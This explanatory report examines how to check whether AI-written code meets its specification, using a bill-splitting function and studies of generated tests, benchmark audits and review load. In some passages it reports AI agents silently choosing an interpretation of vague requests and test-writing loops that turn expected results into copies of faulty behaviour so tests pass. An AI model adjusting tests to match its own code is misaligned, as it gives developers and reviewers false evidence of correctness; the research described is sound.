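# Checking whether AI-generated code behaves as specified, and ranking changes by risk for human review

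## What has to be checked, and why human reading no longer suffices

Programmers mainly use software testing and code review to find out whether an edit to a program is fit to release. A test runs the program and compares the result with an expected one. In a review, a colleague reads the edited lines and approves them or asks for more work. Teams that rely on both need the people who read code to roughly keep up with the people who write it. AI coding agents, which are programs built on large language models, have upset that balance. An agent takes a request in ordinary language, writes the code, runs it and revises it. It can do this many times a day for every developer in a company, while the developers read no faster than before.

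Programmers call a proposed edit to a codebase a change. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, calls it a "pull request", and Meta calls it a "diff".

### How a change reaches production

A change to production, the live system that customers use, starts as a request. Suppose a restaurant app needs a function, `split_bill(total, n)`, that divides a bill among diners. The total is a whole number of cents, at least 0, and n, the number of diners, is at least 1. The function must return n shares, each a whole number of cents, that add up to the total and differ from one another by at most one cent. For 10 cents among 3 diners, it could return [4, 3, 3].

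A developer can hand this request to an agent. The one described in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* works in a temporary environment of its own, where it explores the existing code, makes its edits on a branch (a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone), and runs tests and linters, which are programs that flag suspicious or untidy code. When a developer assigns it a logged issue, the agent always opens a pull request, and it asks for that person's review when it finishes, according to GitHub. Say that the agent comes back with this:

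```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

In Python, `//` is whole-number division, which drops any remainder. Each person pays `total // n`, so splitting 10 cents among 3 people gives [3, 3, 3], which is one cent short. The function also returns [3, 3, 3] for 9 cents, which is correct, so the agent's test would have passed if it used 9 cents.

According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a pull request gives reviewers one place to find a description and discussion of the change, the results of automated tests and builds, the differences between the old and new files, and anything that still blocks the change, such as a missing approval. One or more reviewers read the differences and comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and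 colleagues, 2026) lists improving the code, passing on knowledge and sharing ownership of the codebase as purposes of review, along with catching defects.

After approval, the change is merged into the main code, but it can still be released gradually. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's guide to running large services, describes sending a small part of the traffic to the new version for a limited time, comparing it with the rest, and then continuing or rolling back. This limits the effect of a faulty version. If a version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. If something goes wrong, engineers revert the change, which restores the earlier code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence, with peer review and automated tests before a staged rollout, and monitoring and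 rollback after it.

A staged release works well for obvious failures. For the simple web service in its example, Google recommends monitoring error codes and response times. The faulty `split_bill` returns no error and runs quickly, so it would pass through the staged release and keep losing cents until somebody reconciled the accounts.

### What counts as right

A specification is a statement of what the code must do. It can be prose, examples, general properties or formal logic; for `split_bill` it is the sentence about n whole-cent shares. Behavioural correctness means that the code, when run, does what the specification requires. A fault is a defect that makes the code behave wrongly on at least one valid input. The faulty function is still right on infinitely many inputs, because it is right whenever n divides the total exactly.

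Maintainability, which is how easily people or agents can understand, modify and extend the code later, is a separate question and needs its own evidence. For example, the faulty one-liner is very easy to read, and a correct version could be unreadable.

A test needs an oracle, which is anything that supplies the expected result to compare with the program's output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats an oracle as a function D that accepts or rejects a piece of observed behaviour, a, and compares it with an ideal oracle G, the "ground truth", which is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)). An unsound oracle can cause false acceptance, passing code that is wrong. D is complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)). An incomplete oracle can cause false rejection, failing code that is right.

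Both errors are easy to make with the restaurant bill. An oracle that checks only whether the shares are within a cent of each other will accept [3, 3, 3] for a 10-cent bill, although the shares total 9 cents. An oracle that insists on exactly [4, 3, 3] will reject [3, 3, 4], although the specification does not set who pays the extra cent. Checking every clause of the specification, and nothing else, avoids both errors. But `split_bill` is an easy case because its specification is short, complete and simple to compute. Barr and colleagues point out that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete. They add that where no specification or automated oracle is adequate, the expected answer ultimately has to come from a person, who may know informally what the software should do.

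### Why passing tests do not settle it

Even a perfect oracle can check only the runs that are tested. For example, the faulty function correctly splits 900 cents among 3 people, 1,000 among 4, 0 among 5, and 7 for a single diner, so tests of these four cases all pass. Coverage, the share of code lines or branches that a set of tests executes, is 100% because the function has one line of working code and every test runs it. Yet none of the tests reveals the fault. False acceptance therefore has two separate causes, a wrong expected result or a missing input.

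With three diners, two out of three totals leave a remainder, so a handful of random bills would almost certainly expose this fault. The four tests miss it because their totals divide evenly. A hand-picked sample gives no basis for estimating how often the code fails on untested inputs.

Testing every input is rarely possible. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users rely on all of them being right because they cannot know in advance which ones they will need. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He proposed reasoning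 from the program's internal structure instead, which is the idea behind formal proof.

Dijkstra also worried about scale. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability something like p<sup>N</sup>. With a hundred components, each 99% likely to be correct, that is about 37%. An error rate that looks negligible in one change therefore becomes significant across thousands.

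Benchmarks for coding agents give some idea of how often code that passes its tests is still wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real issue from an open-source project and judges its patch with tests that the agent cannot see. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed all of those tests, counting only new tests that the agent's patch failed and the reference fix passed. It found such tests for 26.8% of the patches. Because this method treats the reference fix as correct, the figure may include some patches that merely differ from the fix on a point the issue left open. Even with a generous allowance for those, the rate of false acceptance is high for a test suite that the field had used to rank its models.

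The same suite also rejects some working solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had this flaw. That rate can't be extended to the rest of the benchmark because the sample wasn't random, but the flawed problems found in the audit alone make up roughly one-sixth of the full set. OpenAI then encouraged people to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

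### The pressure on reviewers

Someone reading code can consider all possible inputs at once, while running it tests only one input at a time. For example, a reader who sees `total // n` in code that splits a bill can ask where the remainder goes, whatever the bill. But reading takes attention, and the attention available for it has not grown with the amount of code.

The clearest figures come from Meta. Adams and colleagues report that over one year, the number of significant lines of code per human-landed diff ("landed" is Meta's word for merged) rose by 105.9%, and the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. If both averages cover roughly the same body of work, lines per developer about tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell by an amount they do not disclose,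 and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. These figures appear at the start of a paper that presents Meta's own automated review system, and they come without exact dates. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because developers use AI help in diffs that count as human work. The overall trend is still hard to doubt, because a company of a very different size reports the same one.

That company sells business software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer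 roughly doubled.

Under the extra load, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Merge rates and revert rates both stayed about level, which is the best evidence, though weak, that quality did not suffer. He and colleagues note that a steady merge rate is little evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automatic. Teams also revert only the faults they notice, and they may never notice an error such as a bill that is one cent too low.

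Reviewers' own accounts fit these records. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026 and asked those with earlier experience how review had changed since AI began writing code:

| Since AI-assisted authoring | Share reporting this | Share reporting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with review volume is harder | 56% | 22% |
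| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Code is subtly incorrect more often | 40% | 26% |

These answers are recollections, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable ones. They also didn't support some of the complaints. For example, as many developers said that changes lacked evidence of adequate testing less often as said this happened more often. But the interviews help illustrate the last row of the table. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after the merge. Another said that reviewers used to check the work of colleagues with a good record only lightly, and that this shortcut fails when nobody knows how much of the code the colleague wrote or even read.

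AI reviewers have not solved the problem, at least at that company. Most of the developers surveyed thought that AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because the most overloaded developers are the first to turn to it.

Some firms have concluded that people should stop reading code altogether. The company StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the line "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Newman and colleagues contrast this with the rules at OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a Linux distribution, which both require human review of every change. Neither approach seems likely to work everywhere. When changes arrive faster than people can read them, mandatory review tends to turn into approval without comment. A ban on human review relies entirely on automated checks,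 but more than a quarter of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests failed closer inspection.

The checks between the two vary widely in strength and cost. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) rates code review as inexpensive to set up but "variable" in reliability, tests as highly reliable but only "for tested paths", and mathematical proof as "absolute" but very expensive. A team that wants to combine them sensibly has to find out what a machine can establish about the behaviour of a change and where human attention should go.

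## Stating the intended behaviour so that it can be checked

Every automated check compares a program with some statement of what it should do, but requests rarely contain a usable one. The restaurant's owner would probably ask for a function to "split the bill evenly", but 10 cents does not divide evenly among 3 people. The function could return [3, 3, 3] and leave the restaurant a cent short, return [4, 4, 4] and overcharge the table by two cents, or charge one diner an extra cent. The one-line function that loses cents is a defensible answer to this request and is wrong only under the fuller specification.

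An agent given the vague request will often pick one of these readings without mentioning it. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a study of what good specifications for agents contain, agents tend to fill gaps with their own assumptions and struggle to notice that information is missing, even when asking for it would improve their solutions.

### Where the intended behaviour comes from

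Testers can find some faults without knowing what a program is for, because a program that crashes or hangs is nearly always wrong. Barr and colleagues call a check that relies on such general knowledge an implicit oracle. It takes little effort and works on almost any program. However, *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that it misses wrong results that cause no visible failure. The result [3, 3, 3] is an example. An implicit oracle can also raise a false alarm. `split_bill(10, 0)` crashes because Python cannot divide by zero, but the developer may want a crash if somebody enters zero diners.

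To judge anything subtler than a crash, a tester has to know the intended behaviour, which is often unwritten. The difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input is called the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them, and sorts the oracles by what evidence could support their verdicts. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Some oracles relied only on what the model had learned in training. These can judge undocumented code, but they leave little evidence to cite if a developer disputes the verdict.

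A developer wondering about the leftover cent would start with the text of the issue, which is the most direct record of what somebody wanted but usually describes one symptom. "A $10 bill split three ways comes out a cent short" establishes that the shares must add up, but not who pays the extra cent. Documentation describes more of the program's behaviour. Barr and colleagues describe it as often partial and ambiguous, because people write it for other people, although developers are more likely to write it than a formal specification.

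The existing program gives an exact answer for any input, so developers can record its results and use them to check that a later change has not altered anything by accident. But this treats current behaviour as correct, so a test recorded from the faulty `split_bill` would pass only if the function returned [3, 3, 3] for a 10-cent bill. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), a paper about testing at Meta, observes that a new feature has no earlier behaviour to record.

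A separate reference program, such as the software in the restaurant's old till, can fill that gap. In the benchmark ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a replacement. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version of the benchmark, the documentation supplies only part of the specification, and agents have to discover the rest by experiment. Four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions probing the original program. But a reference program has its own faults, and running it cannot show which of its behaviours matter to anyone. It also has to be independent. Mughal and Bilal consider agreement among several programs by the same model weaker evidence than a match with a separately developed program.

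If none of these sources settles who pays the extra cent, somebody has to ask the owner, and even then there may be more than one answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a system has a single true oracle, since individual engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct. For example, the restaurant's accountant wants the shares to add up to the bill, while a diner may care more about paying the same as everyone else.

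### Writing acceptance criteria

Suppose the owner replies that the shares must add up to the bill exactly, that no two shares should differ by more than a cent, and that it doesn't matter who pays the extra. The developer can turn this into acceptance criteria, checkable conditions that the finished code must meet. With the same limits on the bill and the number of diners, these criteria are equivalent to the specification given earlier.

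| Criterion | Wrong answer it excludes, for 10 cents and 3 diners |
|---|---|
| There is one share for each diner | [5, 5] |
| Every share is a whole number of cents | [3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓] |
| The shares add up to the bill | [3, 3, 3] |
| No two shares differ by more than one cent | [5, 3, 2] |
| Any diner may pay an extra cent | None: [4, 3, 3], [3, 4, 3] and [3, 3, 4] are all right |

Each wrong answer breaks only the criterion beside it, so dropping any of the first four would let a wrong answer through.

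The criteria also determine the amounts, though not the order of the shares. Let q be the smallest share and k the number of diners who pay q + 1, where k is less than n because at least one diner pays q. The shares add up to nq + k, which must equal the bill, so q is the bill divided by n, rounded down, and k is the remainder.

The last criterion is there to stop a tester from inventing a rule about the order. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) uses almost the same function in its experiments, with different rules. In that version the extra cents go to the first recipients, so [3, 3, 4] is wrong, and the function must raise an error if there are zero recipients. Both sets of rules are sensible, so a tester who doesn't know which one applies can only guess.

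### What two audits of curated tests found

Even specialists often write tests that don't match the stated request. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

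In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One issue was a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the issue, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the maintainers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in one change, and the benchmark tested all three although its description covered only one.

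A model can also pass a test like this for the wrong reason. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly requested in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so both figures may be too low. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

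The forum post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders can't easily reconcile the two results.

OpenAI sorts most of the flaws into four types, which `split_bill` can illustrate:

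| Flaw | How it could arise with `split_bill` | Error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a helper function that the request never mentions | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The request says "split the bill evenly", and the tests require the first diner to pay the extra cent | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests use only bills that divide exactly | False acceptance |
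| Misleading prompt | The request says to round every share down, and the tests require the shares to add up to the bill | False rejection of code that follows the request |

The last row depends on what counts as the specification. If the owner really wants the shares to add up, the tests correctly reject the code, but the mistake is in the request and can't be fixed by changing the code.

False acceptance is harder to notice because it leaves no failed run to investigate. Human reviewers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while the agent review found it in only 4.1%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from failures, so it could reveal little about wrong code that passes, which *SWE-Proof* measured.

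OpenAI attributes much of this to the tasks' origin in open-source projects, where maintainers discuss an issue at length and then write tests for the particular fix they chose. The description, code and tests do not always match afterwards. Most companies' test suites grow in much the same way, so a team that gives an agent an old issue and the existing tests should expect the same mismatches.

### Does writing the specification first help?

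Many developers now write a specification before an agent writes any code, a practice called spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them from 2025 or later. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro typically call for a specification in ordinary language, then a design and a list of tasks.

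Teams differ in how long they rely on the specification. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a range of approaches. In "spec-first" work, the specification guides the first version of the code, which may then diverge from it. "Spec-anchored" teams maintain both and use tests to keep them in agreement. In "spec-as-source" work, developers edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it.

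*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about correctness. Onagh and Nayebi asked 72 people with some training in requirements to complete a small Python task with ChatGPT-4o, then ran 33 hidden tests on each result. Code from participants who wrote no specification failed an average of 21.5 tests. A light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria and constraints reduced this only to 19.7. A third group also had to list rules that every valid result obeys, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and ways to break ties. Their code failed an average of 11.4 tests, 47.2% fewer than code written without a specification. Participants who wrote no specification overestimated their pass rate by 23 percentage points, while the third group underestimated theirs by 22.

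This result is encouraging, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In an adjusted analysis, the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only one of the 24 people in the most detailed group passed every test. The hidden tests also enforced "plausible domain rules" that the task descriptions never stated, so some failures may have been false rejections of the kind OpenAI found. The study also used ChatGPT-4o, which is far weaker than current agents.

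The odds of passing a hidden test were 0.37 times as high when the specification included acceptance criteria. This may mostly reflect the difference between the light-template and detailed-template groups rather than an effect of the criteria, because the light template had a heading for acceptance criteria and the detailed one, as published, did not.

Haeri and Ghelichi tested newer models and varied the prompt for the tests instead of the prompt for the code. Two Claude models wrote 48 drafts of eight small functions, and 30 of the drafts had faults. One of the two models then wrote tests without seeing the drafts. When it was given only the vague request and a reminder to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, its tests caught 18 of the 30 faulty drafts. When it was also given explicit rules and wrote one test for each, its tests caught all 30. With the same rules in a plain paragraph,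 they caught 27, so the content mattered much more than the format.

Explicit rules also kept tests from rejecting correct code. On three other functions, tests written from the request alone did so in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests written from the rules. But the benefit has limits. The researchers deliberately chose requests that hid edge cases, and on eight tasks where the algorithm was the difficult part, the models made no mistakes for tests to catch.

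More detail does not always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), an exploratory study, reports a case where removing an important constraint from a prompt led to correct code. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* cites research showing that unnecessary requirements in agents' instruction files can also make the agents less successful. Advocates tend to quote the best results. For example, *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) repeats a figure from other studies of up to 50% fewer errors.

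Everyday practice is less careful than these experiments. Most of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found that specifications made agents more reliable, but could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text AI companies bill for) and took about twice as long, but that it could not prove the code was any better.

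Agents also draft most of the specifications, and most users of the tools read them only in part or leave the review to another agent. In the student projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, 86% of specifications listed acceptance criteria, but 14% of specifications were added in the same commit (saved set of edits) as the code they described. One entire prompt was "you can write the spec". A specification produced this way may record only the agent's guess about the leftover cent. Most interviewees who set or checked acceptance criteria themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not mention verification as a problem. This is only an association, but it suggests that a person's time is best spent on the criteria.

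### The cost of a complete specification

Sceptics object that a complete specification costs as much as the program, because anyone who has decided what should happen in every case has already done the hard part of programming. For `split_bill` they have a point. The five criteria are longer than a function that meets them:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [total // n + (1 if i < total % n else 0) for i in range(n)]
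```

Here `total % n` is the remainder, and the function adds one cent to that many shares.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) accepts the comparison and argues that the specification is the real program, and that teams should review it instead of the generated code. This would work if agents followed specifications faithfully and people kept them current. Agarwal and colleagues heard of failures of both kinds. In their example, an agent might make a session expire after 60 minutes when the specification says 30, or the team might later decide on 60 and forget to update the specification. A check can reveal the mismatch, but a person still has to say which number is right.

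A specification can be useful long before it is complete. If code splits a bill, checking that the shares add up to the total exposes a missing cent even if nobody specifies anything else. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from five tasks, the tests caught 6 of 30 faults instead of all 30, but the remaining tests still gave correct verdicts. Teams can also leave out implementation details, which make specifications longer and quicker to go out of date. An estimated 77.6% of the specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' sample of active, popular repositories include such details, often down to function names or library versions.

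Writing the rules is also easier than deciding what they should say. Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks needed about five rules each, and a model could draft most of them, but it tended to leave out the unusual cases that catch faults. Somebody who knows the business has to decide what should happen in those cases. Without a specification, the agent decides, and it may let the restaurant lose a cent. Writing a formal specification is even more demanding, and Khachaturov tells students that "you must know exactly what you want" to do it.

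Few teams will do this for every change. Most of the tool users who explained their choice to Agarwal and colleagues decided by size or complexity, writing specifications for large features and skipping them for small jobs and bug fixes. Some practitioners decided by risk or uncertainty instead, which seems wiser. `split_bill` is too short to need a specification if size is the test, but a mistake in it could affect every bill that leaves a remainder.

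## How far AI-written tests can be trusted

Coding agents usually write tests along with the code. The agent that produced the one-line `split_bill` might add this one:

```python
def test_split_bill():
    assert split_bill(10, 3) == [3, 3, 3]
```

In Python, `assert` raises an error if the condition after it is false. This test passes because its expected result, [3, 3, 3], matches the faulty function's output, including the missing cent. If a developer later fixes the function, the test will fail, making the fix look like a mistake.

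### Four ways a generated test goes wrong

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, such as a function. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides such a test into a prefix, which sets things up and calls the code, and an oracle. In the test above, the prefix is well chosen, since 10 does not divide evenly by 3, and only the oracle is at fault.

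A generated test can go wrong in ways other than recording the code's present behaviour as correct. It may not run, for example because the model misspelt the function's name. It may assert a result that neither the code nor the specification supports, such as [4, 4, 4]. Or it may be correct but miss the fault, as a test with a 9-cent bill does.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) counts all these outcomes. The study used 318 faulty methods (Java's name for functions) from open-source projects and the developers' later fixes. Eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote tests after seeing the faulty version, and the researchers ran the tests on both the faulty and fixed versions. The table pairs each outcome with a `split_bill` test that would produce it.

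| Test | On the faulty code | On correct code | Share of tests in the Java study |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert splitbill(10, 3) == [4, 3, 3]` | Does not run | Does not run | 19% |
| `assert split_bill(10, 3) == [4, 4, 4]` | Fails | Fails | 16% |
| `assert split_bill(9, 3) == [3, 3, 3]` | Passes | Passes | 58% |
| `assert split_bill(10, 3) == [3, 3, 3]` | Passes | Fails | 4% |
| `assert sum(split_bill(10, 3)) == 10` | Fails | Passes | 3% |

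The 19% is what remains after subtracting the other shares, so it is approximate.

A developer normally has only one version of the code and doesn't know whether it is faulty. On the faulty version, the harmless 9-cent test and the test that records the fault both pass, while the mistaken [4, 4, 4] test and the test that finds the missing cent both fail. The developer can tell the two passing tests apart, or the two failing ones, only by checking the specification.

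A failing AI-written test is particularly weak evidence that the code is wrong. Roughly five out of six tests that ran and failed on the faulty code also failed on the fixed code. After a few such false alarms, a developer or an agent may start changing expected results to match the code, even in tests that found a real fault, and those tests would then pass despite the fault.

The 58% that pass on both versions are still useful for regression testing, because they record correct behaviour and can catch a later change that breaks it. In another review, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass can therefore mean different things. If a model derived the expected results from the code, a pass shows that the behaviour has not changed since then. It is evidence of correctness only if the expected results came from a source other than the code.

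### How many generated tests are valid

Researchers usually call a test valid if it runs and passes on a correct program. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same models the fixed code to work from, 37% of the tests were still invalid on average, because 21% did not compile and another 16% failed. The share of invalid tests ranged from 29% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Models that write tests from a description alone have no code to copy from. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% to 51% of the tests written by Gemma, a small Google model, were valid on one benchmark, and 54% to 73% of those written by a much larger Qwen model were valid on another. It also cites an earlier study in which the share of invalid tests was often 34% to 62%. Across these results, about a quarter to two-thirds of generated tests are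 invalid.

Vague descriptions are partly to blame, since explicit rules put an end to the false rejections in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment.

Errors that stop a test from running are the easiest to fix, because the compiler reports them and a tool can send the report back to the model. Chu and colleagues conclude that these repair loops help make tests executable, but that their effect on expected results and fault detection varies. The loops can also do harm. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of repair with the faulty code in view gave each model an average of 18 more tests that caught a fault and 32 more that recorded a fault as expected behavior. When the models worked from a written description instead, repair added 36 tests that caught a fault and 18 that recorded one.

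Another remedy is to look for agreement. Taherkhani and colleagues ask a model for test outlines without expected results, have it complete each outline many times, and keep the most common answer. They then discard any test that fails on the most widely supported of several candidate programs. This improved validity by up to 39%. However, voting can't remove a mistake that most of the answers share, and different models often make the same mistakes.

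### Writing the code before the tests

An agent that has just written faulty code may repeat the same misunderstanding in the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They used three public benchmarks of Python tasks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which supply a description, a correct reference program and a set of tests for each task. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini each wrote ten solutions per task, at a setting that encourages variety.

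To find faults that were not obvious, the researchers ran the solutions on the benchmarks' own tests and discarded any that passed every test, crashed, or failed more than half. If several faulty solutions to a task were left, the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests in a new conversation, given the task description, the faulty code, or both. They were allowed to fix tests that did not compile but not tests that failed, because a tool that changes failing tests until they pass cannot find a fault.

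Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference program give different results on its input. To detect the fault, the test must also fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference. The [3, 3, 3] test for a 10-cent bill triggers the fault in `split_bill` without detecting it.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Adding the faulty code reduced detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points, and providing only the code reduced it by 15.1. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant, so the description helped little once the model had the code.

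A further experiment imitated ordinary work with an agent by keeping everything in one conversation. The researchers gave the model the request for code, inserted the faulty program as its reply, and then asked it for tests. The tests detected the fault about 14% of the time.

Three popular prompting techniques were also tried, but none closed the gap. In one, the model summarised the code before writing tests; in another, it reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour; in the third, it drafted the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. The table gives the loss in detection, in percentage points, compared with tests written from the description alone.

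| Model | Description and code | Summary of the code | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-checking | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

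Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the difference. The tests executed about 97% of the lines in most conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-checking and 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults with self-checking. Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults while detecting the most. This suggests that the tests' expected results caused the difference, although the researchers did not measure those directly.

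The advantage also held when the descriptions were poor. On MBPP, the researchers repeated the experiment with descriptions that left out details, used vaguer wording or had altered syntax and formatting. Tests written from these detected 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points more faults, respectively, than tests written with the code in view. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original.

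This is good news for teams with incomplete specifications, but MBPP consists of introductory exercises, where a model can often fill in the missing words. It could not infer a rule specific to one business, such as who pays the extra cent when a restaurant splits a bill.

The experiment has other limits. The models were mostly small and inexpensive, the programs were short, and the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find. They also used only tasks that already had at least one wrong solution. Some of the task descriptions may be easy to misread, which might help explain why even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults.

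*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower detection in a related experiment with the same five models and 6,066 faulty programs. The generated test suites triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. These faults were harder, since fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered each one. The test generator also ran with its default settings, so it may have repaired failing tests as well as broken ones.

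When the models rewrote the expected results from the task description, without seeing the code, fault detection rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. The average gain was only about 6.6 points, even though the test inputs were already known to trigger the faults.

A developer can easily ask for the tests in a new conversation, supplying the specification and the function's name and arguments but not its code. If the prompt for `split_bill` leaves out `total // n`, the model has no particular reason to write a test that requires [3, 3, 3].

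### Larger and newer models

Zhao and colleagues' Java study is the closest thing to a replication on larger models, and its results are surprisingly similar to the Python figures. When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, they caught an average of 45 of the 318 faulty methods, or 14%. When the researchers had each model describe what the method was meant to do, then removed the code before asking for tests, the average rose to 73, or 23%. The close match is partly luck, because the languages and faults differ, but the change was in the same direction in both studies.

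| What the model had when writing tests | Faulty methods caught, of 318 |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 |
| Faulty code and the model's description of it | 52 |
| Neither, only the surrounding class and the method's signature | 55 |
| The model's description | 73 |
| The model's description, written after a search for mistakes | 87 |

Even giving the models no account of the behaviour at all worked better than giving them the faulty code.

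One Java method compares two pieces of text and should return true if they contain the same characters. The faulty version returned false for identical text stored in two different Java types. A model given this code wrote a test that expected false. When the model was given only a description it had derived from the same code, it wrote a test that expected true, which exposed the fault.

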